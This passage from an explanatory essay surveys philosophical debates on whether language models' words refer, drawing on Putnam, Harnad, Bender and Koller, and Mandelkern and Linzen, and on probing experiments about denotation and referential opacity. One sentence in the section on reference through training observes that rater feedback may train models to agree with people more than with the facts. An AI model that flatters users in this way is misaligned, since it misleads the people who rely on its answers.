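Conceptual role has trouble explaining reference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have drawn the same inferences from "water" but talked about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill write that the right relations between concepts let you determine what a word refers to. Twin Earth is a counterexample unless those relations include contact with the liquid.

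*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects more broadly that the patterns models learn are "shadows of meaningful human language use, not meaning itself". It argues that the human reader connects the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" to the city of Paris, so models get around the grounding problem without solving it. But this assumes that contact with the world is essential to meaning, which Piantadosi and Hill dispute.

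### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference matters but deny that it depends on what a speaker has experienced. They describe a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence crediting him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he makes a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't refer to anyone.

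On this view, the difference is that Luke belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Philosophers call the general position externalism. Putnam's example is that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they mean beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to people who know the difference.

A language model may have learned "Peano" from the same text that Luke read. Bender and Koller are right that the model receives only strings, but these strings have a history of referring to things, and a speaker can benefit from that history without having access to it. Whether the model's words refer then depends on whether it belongs to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model looks much more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have proved it. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything, even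 if its words do.

The most serious objection concerns intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites the philosopher Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They argue that young children refer to things without any explicit thoughts about their speech community, so an implicit intention must be enough, and that whether models have one is an open question.

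They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English only through a text screen. Most people would accept that when Izzy writes "Peano", he means Peano. The comparison with a language model is less convincing than it seems, because Izzy is a person who sends messages like "Get me out of here!" Readers may credit him with reference because they assume he has intentions.

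### Reference through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set two conditions for an internal state to refer. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training or evolution must have selected it because it carries that information. They argue that text can satisfy the first condition, since most people also know about things like enriched uranium only from others. For the second, they point to the further training of chatbots, in which human raters reward truthful answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training can favour states that carry information about the world.

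The weak point is that raters reward answers they believe, and some of those are false. Training may therefore select for agreement with people as much as for agreement with the facts. Harnad's objection is more basic. He accepts that words can be grounded indirectly through other people's words, but not "all the way down". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a direct relation to things in the world is what matters, but thinks they haven't solved the problem.

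### What the views predict about probes

| View | What meaning or reference requires | What a high coreference score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Ability to recognise and handle enough of the things named | Nothing about reference |
| Bender and Koller | A learned relation between expressions and intents | At most a reflection of meaning in the text |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The right relations between internal states | Part of what meaning consists in |
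| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Information about the world that training selected | Little without evidence about the world and the training |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | A history of use in a speech community | Nothing either way |

The sceptics can accept a perfect score on linking mentions, because Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn "deep syntax" from form alone, such as a graph of how the words in a sentence are related in meaning. A coreference chain is a similar structure. So the language models' success on pronouns doesn't refute the sceptics' view, nor does the translation encoders' chance score support it.

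If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a probe can't show whether a model's words refer to things in the world. In the 2020 pronoun study, the transformer did better than the LSTM, but both had learned from the same text. Any name they produced had the same history, so one model's "Peano" would refer if the other's did. A model's internal workings might matter if reference also requires an implicit intention, but a coreference probe doesn't test for intentions.

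Probes matter most to Piantadosi and Hill, who think we can learn what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick takes a similar position. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, researchers should study whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, instead of relying on thought experiments. Even on these views, coreference is a small part of the evidence, because linking "She" to Maria doesn't show whether a model has the right concept of a hospital.

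In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) tries to combine the history of words with evidence from inside models. A word's history may explain why "Paris" is connected to a place, but not how a model picks out Paris, France, in one text and Paris, Texas, in another. Rhee argues that studies of hidden states can help explain this, but that they support at most a "derivative" form of reference inherited from human language. This gives probes a reasonable role in explaining how a model uses words that may already refer.

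Researchers remain divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Learning what formulas stand for

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to this dispute. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, they tested whether models could learn which expressions have the same denotation (the thing or value an expression stands for).

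They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". Each formula stands for either true or false. The language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression's denotation $d$ never depends on its context $c$:

$$d(e \mid c) = d(e)$$

A second language has the same formulas, but in it "(not T)" also reverses every T in the part of the formula it is joined to. The formula "(not T) or (T or F)" is true in the first language but false in the second, where the T in the last bracket stands for false.

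Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of model, each with about 87 million parameters, on pairs of formulas with equal values, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". One kind processed text from left to right, like GPT-2, and the other filled in hidden words, like BERT. They then trained probes to judge whether two new formulas had the same value. They also tested the models directly by comparing the probabilities of T and F in a blank whose correct answer depended on a formula's value. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

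| Test | Left-to-right, fixed meanings (%) | Left-to-right, context-dependent (%) | Fill-in, fixed meanings (%) | Fill-in, context-dependent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe that can weight every position | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Direct test | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Both kinds of model learned the language with fixed meanings, and context-dependence made learning harder, especially for the fill-in model. The 82.5% figure somewhat overstates the drop, because one of the five probe runs failed completely while the other four averaged about 91%. A failed probe can also be misleading. On the first language, the fill-in model scored 50.1% with the simple probe, although it could evaluate formulas directly with 95.4% accuracy.

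These results count against the claim that a model trained on strings can never learn to evaluate expressions, but they don't refute Bender and Koller's main argument. The equals signs marked which formulas had the same value. Bender and Koller had already accepted that tests stating a program's correct output, which are similar, could provide partial grounding for a model trained on computer code. The models also needed very favourable data. Without trivial statements such as "$a = a$", the simple probe stayed at chance even on the left-to-right model. Finally, T and F stand only for truth values, so a model could master the language without any connection to objects.

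### Superman and Clark Kent

In natural language, a name's contribution to a sentence can depend on context, as a pronoun's does. If Superman can fly, so can Clark Kent, because they are the same man. But "Lois believes Superman can fly" may be true while "Lois believes Clark Kent can fly" is false, if Lois doesn't know that Clark is Superman. Philosophers call a context like "Lois believes" referentially opaque, because replacing one name with another for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true.

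English therefore isn't strongly transparent. If the two names stood for the same thing in every context, and the meaning of a sentence depended only on its parts, the two sentences about Lois would both be true or both be false. Opacity also shows why meaning involves more than coreference. A system that correctly put "Superman" and "Clark Kent" in one chain would still misinterpret the sentences about Lois if it treated the names as interchangeable.

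Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL and BERT-large on pairs of sentences that differed only in how they described something. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" isn't equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that they are the same person. A probe received one vector for each sentence and predicted whether the two sentences were equivalent.

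With single clauses, the probe could succeed just by detecting verbs like "wants". The researchers therefore joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". The answer then depended on which clause contained the change.

| Sentences | GPT-2-XL (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One clause | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Two clauses, all pairs | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| Two clauses, equivalent pairs | 85.3 | 72.4 |
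| Two clauses, non-equivalent pairs | 15.5 | 29.6 |

With two clauses, the probe mostly predicted "equivalent" and did no better than guessing. Comparing the sentence vectors without a trained probe also gave no clear evidence that either model represented the difference.

This result covers models from 2018 and 2019, the larger of which had 1.5 billion parameters, and it can't be extended to current ones. It isn't conclusive even for those models, because the probe read a single vector per sentence, as in the inference test of translation encoders. The experiment with formulas had already shown that such a probe can miss what a model has learned.

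### Does training on images change the argument?

Many current models learn from images as well as text, which matters most to the sceptics. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with perceptual data, but the two have to be connected. A model given English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos would have no way to learn which words go with which pictures.

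Experiments suggest that models can learn such connections, but not reliably. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) traced how links between words and perceptual input arose in models trained in a small artificial setting, and found similar trends with conversations about real images. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) tested seven vision-language models, including GPT-4V, and found that they often failed to connect a picture of something with facts they had learned about it. Larger models had the same problem.

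Harnad wrote in 1990 that an image in a camera doesn't mean the object it shows, so he wouldn't consider pictures alone enough for reference. He thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle things for itself might be able to refer to them. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained on images would still have only mediated access to the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine a model trained on complete recordings of what people see, hear and do over a lifetime. Despite its very rich sensory data, the model would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. In a blog post about the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they find robots trained on images, language and actions together more interesting, because such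 training selects internal states that help the robot succeed in the world. Mandelkern and Linzen think images make no difference to whether "Peano" refers, since Luke has never seen Peano either.

People born blind provide some evidence about how much perceptual knowledge language can carry. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), what they learn from language about how animals look matches what sighted people know on most dimensions, but differs on colour. Harnad replies that blind people can understand these descriptions because their other senses have already grounded enough words. A model trained only on text has no other senses, so the comparison is evidence that text contains a lot of information about appearance, but not that text alone is enough for reference.

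Training on images also does little to help a model resolve pronouns. It may strengthen the case that the model connects the word "flowers" with real flowers, but the model still has to work out from the text whether Maria or Elena brought them.
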